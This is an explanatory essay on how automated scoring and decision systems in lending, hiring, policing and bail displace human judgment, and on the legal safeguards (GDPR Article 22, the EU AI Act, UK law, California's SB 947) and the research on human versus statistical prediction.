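# How automated optimisation systems displace human judgment in organisations, and the safeguards meant to keep people in authority

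## What it means for a system to displace human judgment

An automated optimiser is software that scores people, claims or actions against a measurable objective, then ranks the possible actions, recommends the one that scores best, or takes it. Many organisations use such software, including lenders assessing loan applications, employers assessing job candidates and police forces assessing suspects. It need not involve artificial intelligence, since a fixed formula that ranks applicants also qualifies. Often a person can still reject the software's choice, but people disagree about how much that person still decides and whether it matters.

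Judgment here means forming a view of what is going on, what matters and what to do about it. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, separates judgment from the decision, which commits the organisation to act; from authority, which is permission to commit it; and from accountability, which is the duty to answer for the decision to someone who can ask questions. These need not all rest with the same person or system. A system displaces a person's judgment when the outcome no longer depends on any view the person has formed, even if the authority and the accountability stay where they were. The term is neutral, since displacement may be the reason for buying the software if it judges better than the person did.

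### A lender with 10,000 applications a day

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a day. Its software scores each one out of 100 on the estimated chance that the applicant will keep up repayments for the first twelve months, then recommends approval at 90 or above and refusal below that. The lender employs twenty loan officers, who work eight hours a day. When a case reaches an officer, the lender's rules forbid acting on it without a sign-off, which is a named person's recorded approval.

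A self-employed plumber wants £6,000 for a van. Whether he gets it is a case decision: it concerns one person and one loan.

Before a lender's automated system scores any applicants, people make architectural decisions about what it predicts, what data it reads, where the cut-off sits, what it may do unaided and which cases must go to a person. These decisions look technical, but they can affect a great many applications. Suppose 400 applicants on an ordinary day score 90 or 91. Raising the cut-off from 90 to 92 changes the recommendation for all 400 from approval to refusal. Over 250 working days, that changes 100,000 recommendations, and the manager who raised the cut-off never read an application. Deciding which cases go to a person matters as much. If all 10,000 of the day's cases go to the lender's 20 officers, each officer has 500 cases and just under a minute for each. If only the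 1,000 cases nearest the cut-off go to them, each officer has 50 cases and more than nine minutes for each, but no person reads the other 9,000 applications.

Real lenders face the same choices. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), a US bank regulator's guide for its examiners, notes that scoring models can predict several outcomes, and that each bank decides how much weight to give the scores and where in the lending process to use them.

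Some rules in the software are human decisions. If the lender bars applicants under 18, a person decided that in advance and the software only applies it. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, draws roughly this line in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The draft treats accepting or rejecting payment cards from a preset list as a human decision, but says that software makes its own decision when it weighs a would-be tenant's history and behaviour. It does not count designing a system as human involvement in the system's decisions, because designers work long before anyone applies and cannot alter a specific outcome. So the manager who moved the cut-off decided roughly how many people the lender would refuse, but did not decide the plumber's application.

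Deployment decisions concern whether to run the system at all. They include going live, extending it from van loans to mortgages, keeping it on through a recession and withdrawing it. At the lender, a credit committee makes these decisions from a summary. Hill describes how this can go wrong with nobody obviously at fault. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves, but the caveats that should have settled the matter have been lost along the way. Hill calls this qualification attrition. At the lender, the lost caveat might be the analyst's note that the software has never been given data from a recession. Hill offers a theory and no data on how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible to anyone who has cut a long report to one page.

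### How the judgment goes missing

The simplest way to displace an officer's judgment is to let the system decide alone. Under the narrower routing rule, 9,000 of the lender's applicants get an automatic yes or no. In the ICO draft's example, a bank sets credit limits the same way. An algorithm weighs risk and marketing potential in real time, and a person looks at the case only if the customer challenges the result. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), gives a larger example. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, standardised school exam grades with an algorithm that drew on each school's past results, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

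A system can also make a decision in practice when a person makes it formally. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, supplies scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. When she asked how the scoring worked, SCHUFA replied that it only provided information and that its clients made the actual decisions. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a score is itself the decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted, the agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender could not, because it generally does not have the information.

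The ruling relies on the fact that banks refuse applicants with poor scores in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, noted that the Court took this fact from the German court that had referred the case, and added that it is less clear that a score is a decision at all. The case would presumably be different if a bank's officers regularly departed from the score. The ICO draws the boundary elsewhere. In its insurance example, the risk score is only a profile of the person, and the automated decision comes when an insurer uses the score to set the premium without meaningful human involvement.

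Even if an officer looks at every application, the software can still fix her options and the order in which she sees the applications. Her screen lists applicants from the highest score down, so she reaches the low-scoring ones at the end of the afternoon. It has one button to approve and one to refuse. She may think the plumber could manage £4,000, but she has no button to offer that amount.

*Meaningful human involvement*, published by the ICO, the British regulator, reports evidence suggesting that recruitment tools do more than support managers' decisions. Most employers believed the tools only supported decisions, since managers looked at the scores and picked the candidates themselves. In one case study, the tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, may look at some ambers, and glances at the reds before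 rejecting them. Although she clicks to decide every case, she exercises judgment only on the candidates at the top of the list.

The EDPS describes a similar example in policing, a tool at Durham Constabulary that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation and frequently followed the tool. The tool may often have been right, so their agreement does not prove that they had stopped thinking. Hill (2026) identifies a subtler risk in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, a paper about what happens when machine evaluation becomes very cheap. Once work arrives scored and ranked, reviewers have to contest a view rather than form one, and they can end up considering only the machine's criteria. Hill adds that scoring cases in advance can also help by directing scarce attention to the unusual ones, and leaves it to experiments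 to find out which effect is larger.

A system can also displace judgment further up, among managers, when it optimises a proxy objective, a measurable quantity used in place of what the organisation wants. Suppose a lender wants to make money over the life of its loans, keep customers who have one bad year and serve small tradespeople in its region, but its software predicts only repayment over twelve months. A loan that fails in month fourteen counts as a success. Managers who used to debate whom the lender should serve can end up discussing the twelve-month repayment rate instead, without anyone deciding to end the earlier debate.

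As Hill notes, a system can show that a proposal satisfies a rubric without showing that the rubric captures what the organisation ought to care about, and a perfectly consistent evaluator will apply a bad criterion everywhere. Reviewing single cases is a weak remedy, because if officers check the recommendations against the same mistaken twelve-month target, the recommendations will look fine. People do exercise judgment at the start, since the ICO found that recruiters set the weights for traits such as adaptability that produce a candidate's "fit" score. It is less clear whether anyone revisits those weights once the scores start to arrive.

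### Who is in charge of the plumber's loan

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, and modelled how a boss can hold one while a subordinate holds the other. An officer who has under a minute per application and cannot see the applicant's accounts has formal authority over the plumber's loan, but real authority lies with the score and whoever chose the cut-off. Hill makes the related point that a threshold can change practical decision rights without any change to the organisation chart. For example, when the lender narrows its routing rule, its officers keep their job titles but make 9,000 fewer decisions a day.

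An override is a person's decision to depart from the system's recommendation, as when the software recommends refusing a plumber's application and the officer approves it after reading the plumber's order book. Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without an assessment that could have led the person to reject them, as when an officer clicks "agree" 500 times a day and never opens a file. The number of overrides doesn't show whether an officer is rubber-stamping. A month without any could mean that the model is excellent, that the officer has stopped reading, or that the officer reads carefully but keeps quiet. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) observes that operators may keep quiet because they fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. It regards a process as equivalent to an automated one when people accept an output mainly because a system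 produced it, and it uses the term "quasi-automation", borrowed from earlier research, for human decisions made under this kind of influence.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the system did not flag. Even a hard-working loan officer can show it. She might refuse a loan because the software read her applicant's pay as £380, even though she can see that the payslip shows £3,800. She might also accept a forged payslip because no warning appeared. Experiments have found this bias in radiologists at every level of experience, so seniority is no obvious protection.

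Deskilling, the loss of the ability to do or judge a task unaided after a system has taken it over, takes longer. For example, a loan officer who once read a sole trader's accounts with ease might find that she no longer can when the software goes down for a week. Deskilling also affects the deployment decisions, because a lender whose officers cannot lend without the software still has the right to withdraw it but has lost much of the practical ability to do so.

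### Approving and monitoring

A good test of any arrangement for human control is to ask what happens when the person does nothing. An approver must act before the system's output takes effect, so a loan application waits until the loan officer approves it. A monitor watches a system that acts by itself and may step in, so the system keeps lending unless the monitor intervenes.

Regulators differ on the role a person should play in automated decisions. The ICO draft requires something close to an approver. It counts human involvement as meaningful only if a person reviews each decision before it applies to anyone and has the authority, training and information to change it. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unreviewed. The EDPS defines oversight as monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene if necessary. It places most emphasis on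 the period before an output takes effect, but its definition does not require a person to review every output before then.

Some laws bring the person in even later. Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that EU rules on copyright and online platforms call for qualified staff in content moderation, but only after the automated decision, and discusses whether their presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic. At the lender, the equivalent is an officer who first opens the plumber's file when the plumber writes in to complain, by which time he may have lost the job he needed the van for.

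People who accept these definitions still disagree about what to do. Some want a human decision in every consequential case. Others would let whichever is more accurate, the person or the machine, decide. A third group would have people exercise authority over design and deployment instead of single cases, and a more pessimistic camp holds that authority gradually passes to the system under any sign-off rule. The dispute covers five questions: whether relying on a system weakens people's ability to judge without it; whether a human reviewer improves the decisions; what makes signing off on a case a real decision; whether approval gates (points in design or deployment where work must stop until a person or body with the power to refuse approves it) keep people in charge; and whether organisations keep human decisions in place when competitors are moving faster.

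## The case for a human decision in every consequential case

Some people hold that an organisation should not dismiss a worker, stop a benefit or refuse a treatment until a person has considered the case and decided it. On this view, software may collect the facts, score them and recommend an outcome, but a person must approve it before it takes effect. It is not enough for someone to monitor the decisions and be able to step in afterwards.

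Unions and doctors have done much to write the requirement for a human decision into California law. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill on firing and discipline. "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around," McNerney said in a press release, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, a 2024 state law that allows only a licensed clinician to refuse an insured patient's treatment as medically unnecessary. A newer measure, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

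Supporters give four main arguments. The first is that a person can see facts the software lacks. This is an argument about accuracy, so in principle it would not apply to a good enough system. The other three, about accountability, hearings and mercy, would hold even if the software never made a factual mistake.

### Facts the system never received

A model scores a case from the data its designers chose to collect. The plumber's order book is not in the lender's data, so the software cannot take it into account, but a loan officer can ask to see it. *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a company that fitted its delivery vans with AI cameras to assess how safely its drivers drove. The system marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and some lost bonuses as a result. A manager who watched the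 footage could have seen that another car had cut the driver off.

This argument holds even if people are no better than automated systems at judging on average, as long as relevant facts sometimes lie outside the data, nobody can list them all in advance, and a person can recognise one when it turns up. Experiments can measure how often reviewers recognise such facts in practice.

### Someone who has to answer for the decision

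A worker who loses her job can ask the manager who fired her for his reasons, and so can a tribunal. The tribunal can't usefully question software. If no person made the decision, the manager can blame the vendor, the vendor can blame the data, and the analyst who prepared the data can deny having fired anyone.

In the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), McNerney cites the case of a California-based software developer whose employer's system fired him because of an error in its data. The system then removed his access to the office and his workstation without any human intervention. He missed three weeks of work without pay before the employer resolved the matter. This is a single case, which the committee took from a 2018 news report, but it illustrates the worry well, because no manager had decided to fire him and so none could give him a reason.

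Supporters also expect a named decider to take more care, since she knows she may have to explain her decision. But she may also take the blame for a choice the software effectively made. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Supporters can reply that the organisation should give her the time and power to decide properly, but that makes their proposal more expensive.

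### A hearing before someone who can change the outcome

Legal scholars have developed this argument the furthest. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. Recipients must be able to state their case in person to an impartial decision-maker. Danielle Citron, an American law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated benefits systems were eroding such protections. One of her proposals was that hearing officers should explain in detail how they relied on a system's output.

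A hearing can improve the decision, because people know things about their own lives that no file contains. Many supporters also think an organisation owes a hearing to anyone it is about to harm seriously, even when the hearing is unlikely to change the result. In either case the listener needs the power to change the outcome, so a call-centre worker who can only read the refusal aloud is not giving a hearing.

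Uber Eats suspended a driver after its facial recognition software failed to recognise him, according to the Labor and Employment Committee's analysis. The company had not told him how the process worked and gave him no effective way to challenge it. It later settled his legal claim.

On its own, though, this argument doesn't justify requiring a human decision in every case, because an organisation could let software decide and offer a hearing to anyone who objects. Supporters of the requirement answer that people with the least time, money or confidence are the least likely to object, and that a worker who wins her appeal after two months may already have missed a rent payment.

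### Refusal and mercy

Suppose an employer dismisses anyone who misses five shifts in a quarter, and a worker misses five because her child is in hospital. The attendance software has counted correctly. The argument for keeping her is that the rule should not be applied to her, and someone must have the authority to decide that. Designers could add an exception for sick children, but other workers will miss shifts for good reasons the designers didn't anticipate, such as a flood or a funeral.

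The US Supreme Court has taken a similar position on the death penalty. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), it struck down a law that made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder, partly because the law left no room to consider the individual defendant and the circumstances of the crime.

People can also refuse to take part. An employer who wants to dismiss 5,000 people on a flimsy pretext needs managers willing to do it, and some of them may object, resign or call a journalist. If software can carry out the dismissals, the employer no longer needs their cooperation.

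Discretion that allows a manager to be merciful also allows him to be unfair. A manager who excuses the worker with a sick child may also excuse his friends. Supporters of human decisions can ask him to record his reasons so that others can check them, but they have to accept that letting people depart from the rule will cause some inconsistency between cases.

### What European and British law count as a human decision

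Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

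Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations could easily avoid it if one click from a clerk made a decision human. Guidance issued by European data protection authorities in 2018 therefore requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and does not accept a token gesture. The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling (case C-634/21) closed another loophole by treating a credit score as the decision when a lender draws strongly on it. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if the person affected never complains.

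Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override high-risk AI systems, but it does not generally require a person to decide each case. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, managing workers and scoring credit as high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

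The exception is software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a match separately before an organisation acts on it, although the Act allows exemptions in areas such as policing and border control. This rule is the closest in the Act to the view that a person should decide every consequential case.

The EU has postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, Europeans who want a human decision on a loan or a job mostly have to rely on Article 22.

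Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can decide by regulation whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful. In its draft guidance, the ICO interprets meaningful involvement strictly, as human review of every decision before it takes effect.

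But the same Act requires human decisions in fewer cases. An organisation may now take most significant decisions by software alone if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. The British lender could therefore let software refuse the plumber and involve a person only if he asked. The definition of meaningful involvement still matters to him, because a lender that passed off rubber-stamped refusals as human decisions would wrongly deny him those safeguards.

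### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers only discipline and dismissal, but it specifies what the human must do. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), applies to public and private employers and to any system that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human discretion and that materially affects people. Employers may not use such a system to break employment or civil rights laws, to infer an employee's race, religion or other protected status, or to predict and punish the exercise of legal rights. Suppose a call centre monitors its staff with a system that records one agent as idle for forty minutes a day and recommends dismissing her. She had logged off her phone during that time to train a new colleague.

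The employer may not rely solely on the system to dismiss her. If it "primarily relies" on the output, further duties apply. The Act does not define that phrase, so an employer could claim that the recommendation was only one of several factors. The Act discourages this by putting the burden of proof on the employer once someone has shown that it used a system to make the decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The opening words of the burden-of-proof clause name "a disciplinary or deactivation decision" but leave out termination, and a court may have to decide whether that was a mistake.

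When the duties apply, the employer must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. She may also use the data that produced the output, which is the weakest point in the Act. She will learn about the trainee if she speaks to the agent's supervisor, but she can instead reopen the call log, find the same forty idle minutes and treat them as corroboration.

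If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to make the decision. This gives the reviewer some power, because her finding binds the employer, but the employer can still dismiss the agent on other grounds. The Act also does not require the reviewer to have any training, seniority or independence from the manager who wants to dismiss the agent.

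When the employer tells the agent that she is losing her job, it must give her a separate written notice. The notice must state that the employer primarily relied on an automated system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also give her a human contact and tell her that the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights. On request, the employer must provide "a meaningful, objective description" of her data that the system used.

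By then the employer has made its decision. The Act gives her no right to put her side beforehand or to appeal, so it meets the hearing argument much less well than Article 22 does. It also makes little provision for mercy. If she had been idle because she was grieving, the output would be accurate, and a reviewer could corroborate it without asking whether dismissal was too harsh. The reviewer might call the output incomplete, but would not have to.

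The civil penalty is $500 per violation. An employer that dismissed 200 people without corroboration would owe $100,000 if a court counted each dismissal as one violation. The state's Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue citations and sue, and public prosecutors can also bring cases. A court can order the employer to stop and can award legal fees and damages, including punitive damages. Workers cannot sue under the Act themselves, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's office confirmed.

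The Act takes effect on 1 July 2027. It exempts some work under federal aviation and defence rules, and unions can waive it in a collective agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management.

### From an investigation to corroboration

McNerney's earlier bill, SB 7 of 2025, also required human review of dismissals, but it covered most other employment decisions too. According to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*, employers would have had to tell workers at least 30 days before starting to use an automated system. Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He agreed that employers could harm workers with such systems, but objected to notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and to a ban on making customer ratings the main input. Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom also wanted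 to see first how well forthcoming privacy regulations worked.

SB 947 started out narrower than SB 7 but stricter than the law Newsom signed. The California Legislature's *SB 947 (McNerney)* describes an early draft that required an independent investigation whenever an employer used an automated system's output even "to assist" in a dismissal or disciplinary decision. By June, the bill required an investigation only when the employer relied primarily on the output. The legislature removed the requirement in the last round of amendments, which LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) dates to 21 August, ten days before the final vote. The marked-up versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show the other changes.

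| | Draft of 4 June 2026 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer must do | Conduct an independent investigation and compile supporting information | Corroborate the decision, if she wishes from the system's own data |
| Who has protection | Employees and independent contractors | Employees only |
| What the worker can obtain | A copy of up to 12 months of data, the system's output and the supporting evidence | A description of the data |
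| Who can enforce it | The Labor Commissioner, prosecutors and workers themselves | The Labor Commissioner and prosecutors |
| Who has the burden of proof | No special rule | The employer, once someone shows that it used a system |

The change to the reviewer's task matters most to the argument about missing facts. An investigator has to look for something the system did not have, such as the trainee in the call centre, but a reviewer who only has to corroborate the system's output can use just the information it already had. The corroboration duty also applies only when employers primarily rely on these systems in dismissals, although a press release from McNerney's office on the day of the final vote promised human oversight and verification whenever employers use them to assist.

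The August amendments made concessions to employers, but they also introduced the burden-of-proof provision. This may be more useful to workers than some of the lost provisions, because a dismissed worker can rarely prove how much weight her manager gave a score.

### The employers' objection

Business groups fought both bills, mainly over cost. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 7 (McNerney) Employment* (2025), a letter asking Newsom to veto the bill, a coalition of employers argued that the definitions would cover even simple scheduling software. They said workers would receive so many notices that the notices would lose their value. They also said that small firms might not know how the software they had bought worked, and that answering a request for data could take HR staff or lawyers dozens of hours.

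The letter also objected to the delay an investigation would cause. If a system caught an IT contractor interfering with customers' accounts, the company would have to give him notice, investigate and hand over data before it could end his contract. If a customer complained that a contractor had behaved inappropriately, the company could not dismiss him at once, even if the complaint involved safety.

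Employers repeated much of this in 2026. They told the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee that SB 947 would expose even the smallest firms to costly litigation over any misstep and discourage the development of tools that could reduce bias in decisions. The Labor and Employment Committee's analysis, written when the bill still allowed workers to sue, cited an estimate that administering it would probably cost the state labour department at least millions of dollars a year.

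After the veto, McNerney promised a bill that kept a human in the decision "without undue burdens on businesses", and the enacted law addresses most of the specific complaints. It requires no advance notices and does not cover contractors. The 2025 letter had itself suggested limiting notices to serious decisions, such as dismissal and discipline, in which people played little or no part, and SB 947 came fairly close to that. An employer that catches an employee tampering with accounts can have someone check the access logs the same morning and then dismiss him. Supporters can also point out that skipping the check has a cost too, since the software developer lost three weeks' pay.

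Those replies work for dismissals, which are fairly rare and do serious harm to one person, but they are harder to make for the lender. It would need about 200 loan officers instead of 20 to give each of its 10,000 daily applications the roughly nine minutes that borderline cases get, and applicants would presumably pay for the extra staff through higher interest rates. Supporters could limit the duty to refusals, or to loans above a certain size, but then they would have to explain why a £6,000 loan for a van is not consequential to the plumber. Britain avoids most of the expense by letting lenders refuse applications automatically if they offer human review on request, but this doesn't help applicants who never request it.

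## The case for letting the more accurate decider decide

The argument about missing facts is the easiest of the four to test, because researchers can give people and a formula the same cases, wait for the outcomes and count how often each was right. They have run comparisons like this since the parole studies of the 1920s, and the results have convinced many of them that human judgment is often worth displacing. These researchers think that whoever or whatever makes fewer mistakes should decide. In a lot of routine work that is a formula, though they don't claim that software always judges better.

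Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who also practised as a psychotherapist, compared two ways of making predictions about people in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A clinical prediction is one that a person reaches by looking over the facts and forming an opinion. A statistical prediction comes from a formula or table, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two on outcomes such as whether a prisoner would stay out of jail on parole, and clinical prediction was not clearly more accurate in any of them.

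The evidence has grown considerably since. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the clinicians in 6 to 16 per cent, with the rest roughly level. Meehl made a stronger claim in a 1996 preface to his book, reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, where he gave clinicians at most 5 per cent of the wins. The average margin is modest, but a formula costs almost nothing to run, so it is the better choice even when the two are equally accurate.

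The clinicians' experience made little difference, and they did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. Sawyer (1966) had already found that clinicians had no advantage even in studies where they had interviews or other information that the formula lacked. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, give the example of parole in Pennsylvania, where three facts from a prisoner's file predicted his conduct better than the rating of an official who had interviewed him, though neither predicted it well. These findings weaken the argument for keeping a person in the room because she may notice something, since on this evidence what she notices usually doesn't improve her prediction.

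### Why a simple formula wins

Suppose that 70 of every 100 loan applicants with a certain record repay. A formula that predicts repayment for all of them is right 70 times. A loan officer studies the files and predicts 70 repayments and 30 defaults, but she can't tell which applicants will default. She will be right about 49 times among those who repay and 9 times among those who don't, or 58 in all. Her proportions are right, but she is less accurate than the formula because predicting a default lowers her expected accuracy unless she has information showing that the applicant is more likely to default than repay.

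Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, explains Meehl's result using statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. The result applies when there are few possible outcomes, the facts are machine-readable, and decisions are scored by their average over many cases. Van loans fit these conditions well. But a credit committee deciding whether to extend the software to mortgages faces a one-off choice with many possible consequences, and Meehl's finding gives little reason to automate that choice.

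People also contradict themselves and one another. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan notes that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that the same judge varies from day to day. If an officer approves an application in the morning but would have refused an identical one at four o'clock, one of those decisions is worse than the other. Even a crude formula avoids this kind of error. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that a formula predicts better than expert intuition even if it only puts the relevant factors on a common scale, counts each in the right direction, and adds them up with equal weights. Most of the skill lies in knowing which factors matter, and people supplied that knowledge.

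In a review of hiring and admissions, Kuncel (2013) similarly distinguishes between collecting information, which people are good at, and combining it, which they are worse at. One of Meehl's early studies, Wittman's 1941 comparison of predictions about shock therapy, shows how the work can be split. The formula used fairly impressionistic judgments of the kind psychiatrists made every day. Adding these up by rule produced much more accurate predictions than the psychiatric staff's own overall verdicts. At the lender, an officer might read the plumber's order book and rate it out of five, then leave the software to work out how much that rating should count.

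### New York's bail judges

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. New York law told judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court, which makes the decision unusually close to a pure prediction. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013, about 760,000 of which had led to a bail decision. They trained a model to estimate each defendant's risk from age, current charge and criminal record, and set aside about 200,000 cases for a final check. The judges had released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed a court date.

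Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes this difficulty, which arises because the judges' own decisions determine which outcomes researchers can see. A judge might jail a man with a short record because he is visibly drunk in court. The model has only the short record to go on, and the released defendants who share it may have been sober.

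Kleinberg and colleagues compared a model with judges by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, even though the court's rota gave them broadly similar defendants. They started with the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges and had the model jail the riskiest of them, one after another, until its release rate matched that of stricter judges. Because everyone the model considered had in fact been released, the researchers had records of what they all went on to do. The model could cut missed court dates as much as the stricter judges did while jailing only about half as many people beyond those the lenient judges had jailed.

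The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the model could also release people whom the judges had jailed. The researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded characteristics, and they then tried more pessimistic assumptions. The model could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. "Crime" here means failing to appear in court, but violent and other offences also fell. The model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

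The researchers trained a second model to imitate the judges. Following it would have produced better results than the judges achieved, presumably because it kept their general policy and dropped their day-to-day variation. According to The Jerusalem Post, the economist Ashesh Rambachan has since found that replacing some judicial decisions with an algorithm's could also remove systematic mistakes.

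These simulations assume a system that decides alone, but a judge who sees a score may ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases. They also don't show that the software a court has bought is accurate. *Psychological AI* cites evidence that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that US courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. That comparison favoured the workers, who were told after each guess whether they had been right. When Lin and colleagues (2020) removed this feedback in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, people predicted less accurately than the tool. Anyone who wants the more accurate decider to decide has to run the comparison for each system, and many organisations have never done so.

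### Giving up on a formula too soon

People often choose a human forecaster over an algorithm even after seeing the algorithm forecast more accurately. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to forecast outcomes such as how well business school applicants would do as students. Some participants first watched an algorithm make forecasts, some watched a person, some watched both and some neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Participants who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, including those who had just watched it beat the person. They lost confidence in it faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

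*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that the effect disappears as the error people see from the AI gets smaller. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. A lender could apply this finding by letting officers move a score by two points. The officers would probably accept the software more readily and the loans would barely change, which is good for accuracy. But it also means a token amount of control is enough to make people comfortable with a decision they mostly don't make.

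### A worse decision still harms someone

Suppose the lender's software refuses 300 creditworthy people a day, and its officers would refuse 400 if they decided every case themselves. Insisting on the officers would then deny loans to 100 more creditworthy people a day. The plumber may be one of them, and although he could ask the officer for her reasons, he would still have no van.

The moral claim is that these people count, and that a policy of leaving decisions to humans must be justifiable to them. They are easier to overlook than a worker fired by faulty software, who makes the news, because nobody can pick them out. A defendant jailed because he drew a strict judge looks like any other defendant. Dawes applied the argument to a woman he overheard complaining that a university had rejected her on mere numbers, without an interview. She asked how they could know what she was like. Dawes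 agreed that they couldn't, but said an interview wouldn't have told them either. He thought it unethical for selectors to trust half an hour's impression over several years of grades without evidence that it did better.

The case for the more accurate decider is a strong reply to anyone who defends human decisions on grounds of accuracy alone. It's weaker against the arguments from accountability, hearings and mercy, whose supporters already accept some loss of accuracy, but they still have to say how much. Accepting 100 wrong refusals a day so that applicants can talk to a loan officer seems hard to defend, while accepting one extra mistake in 1,000 dismissals so that employees get a proper hearing might be reasonable.

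Counting mistakes also leaves out how they are distributed. Officers' errors are scattered, so an applicant whom one lender wrongly refuses may do better at the next. A formula makes the same error about everyone with the same record, so if several lenders buy it, they will all wrongly refuse the same people. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, show how such errors can follow racial lines. An algorithm discriminates when its inputs differ systematically between white and Black defendants who are equally likely to misbehave. Using New York bail data, they removed those differences and corrected for the unobserved outcomes, which also made the predictions more accurate. Defenders of formulas can fairly say that nobody can repair a judge this way, but someone still has to look for the fault in the formula.

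### The broken leg

Meehl supplied the standard objection himself. In *Wanted – A Good Cookbook* (1956), he granted that clinicians have some powers of their own. A year later, in *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, he described a formula that gives a 90 per cent chance that a particular professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then a doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick with the formula, which ignores broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the data behind it.

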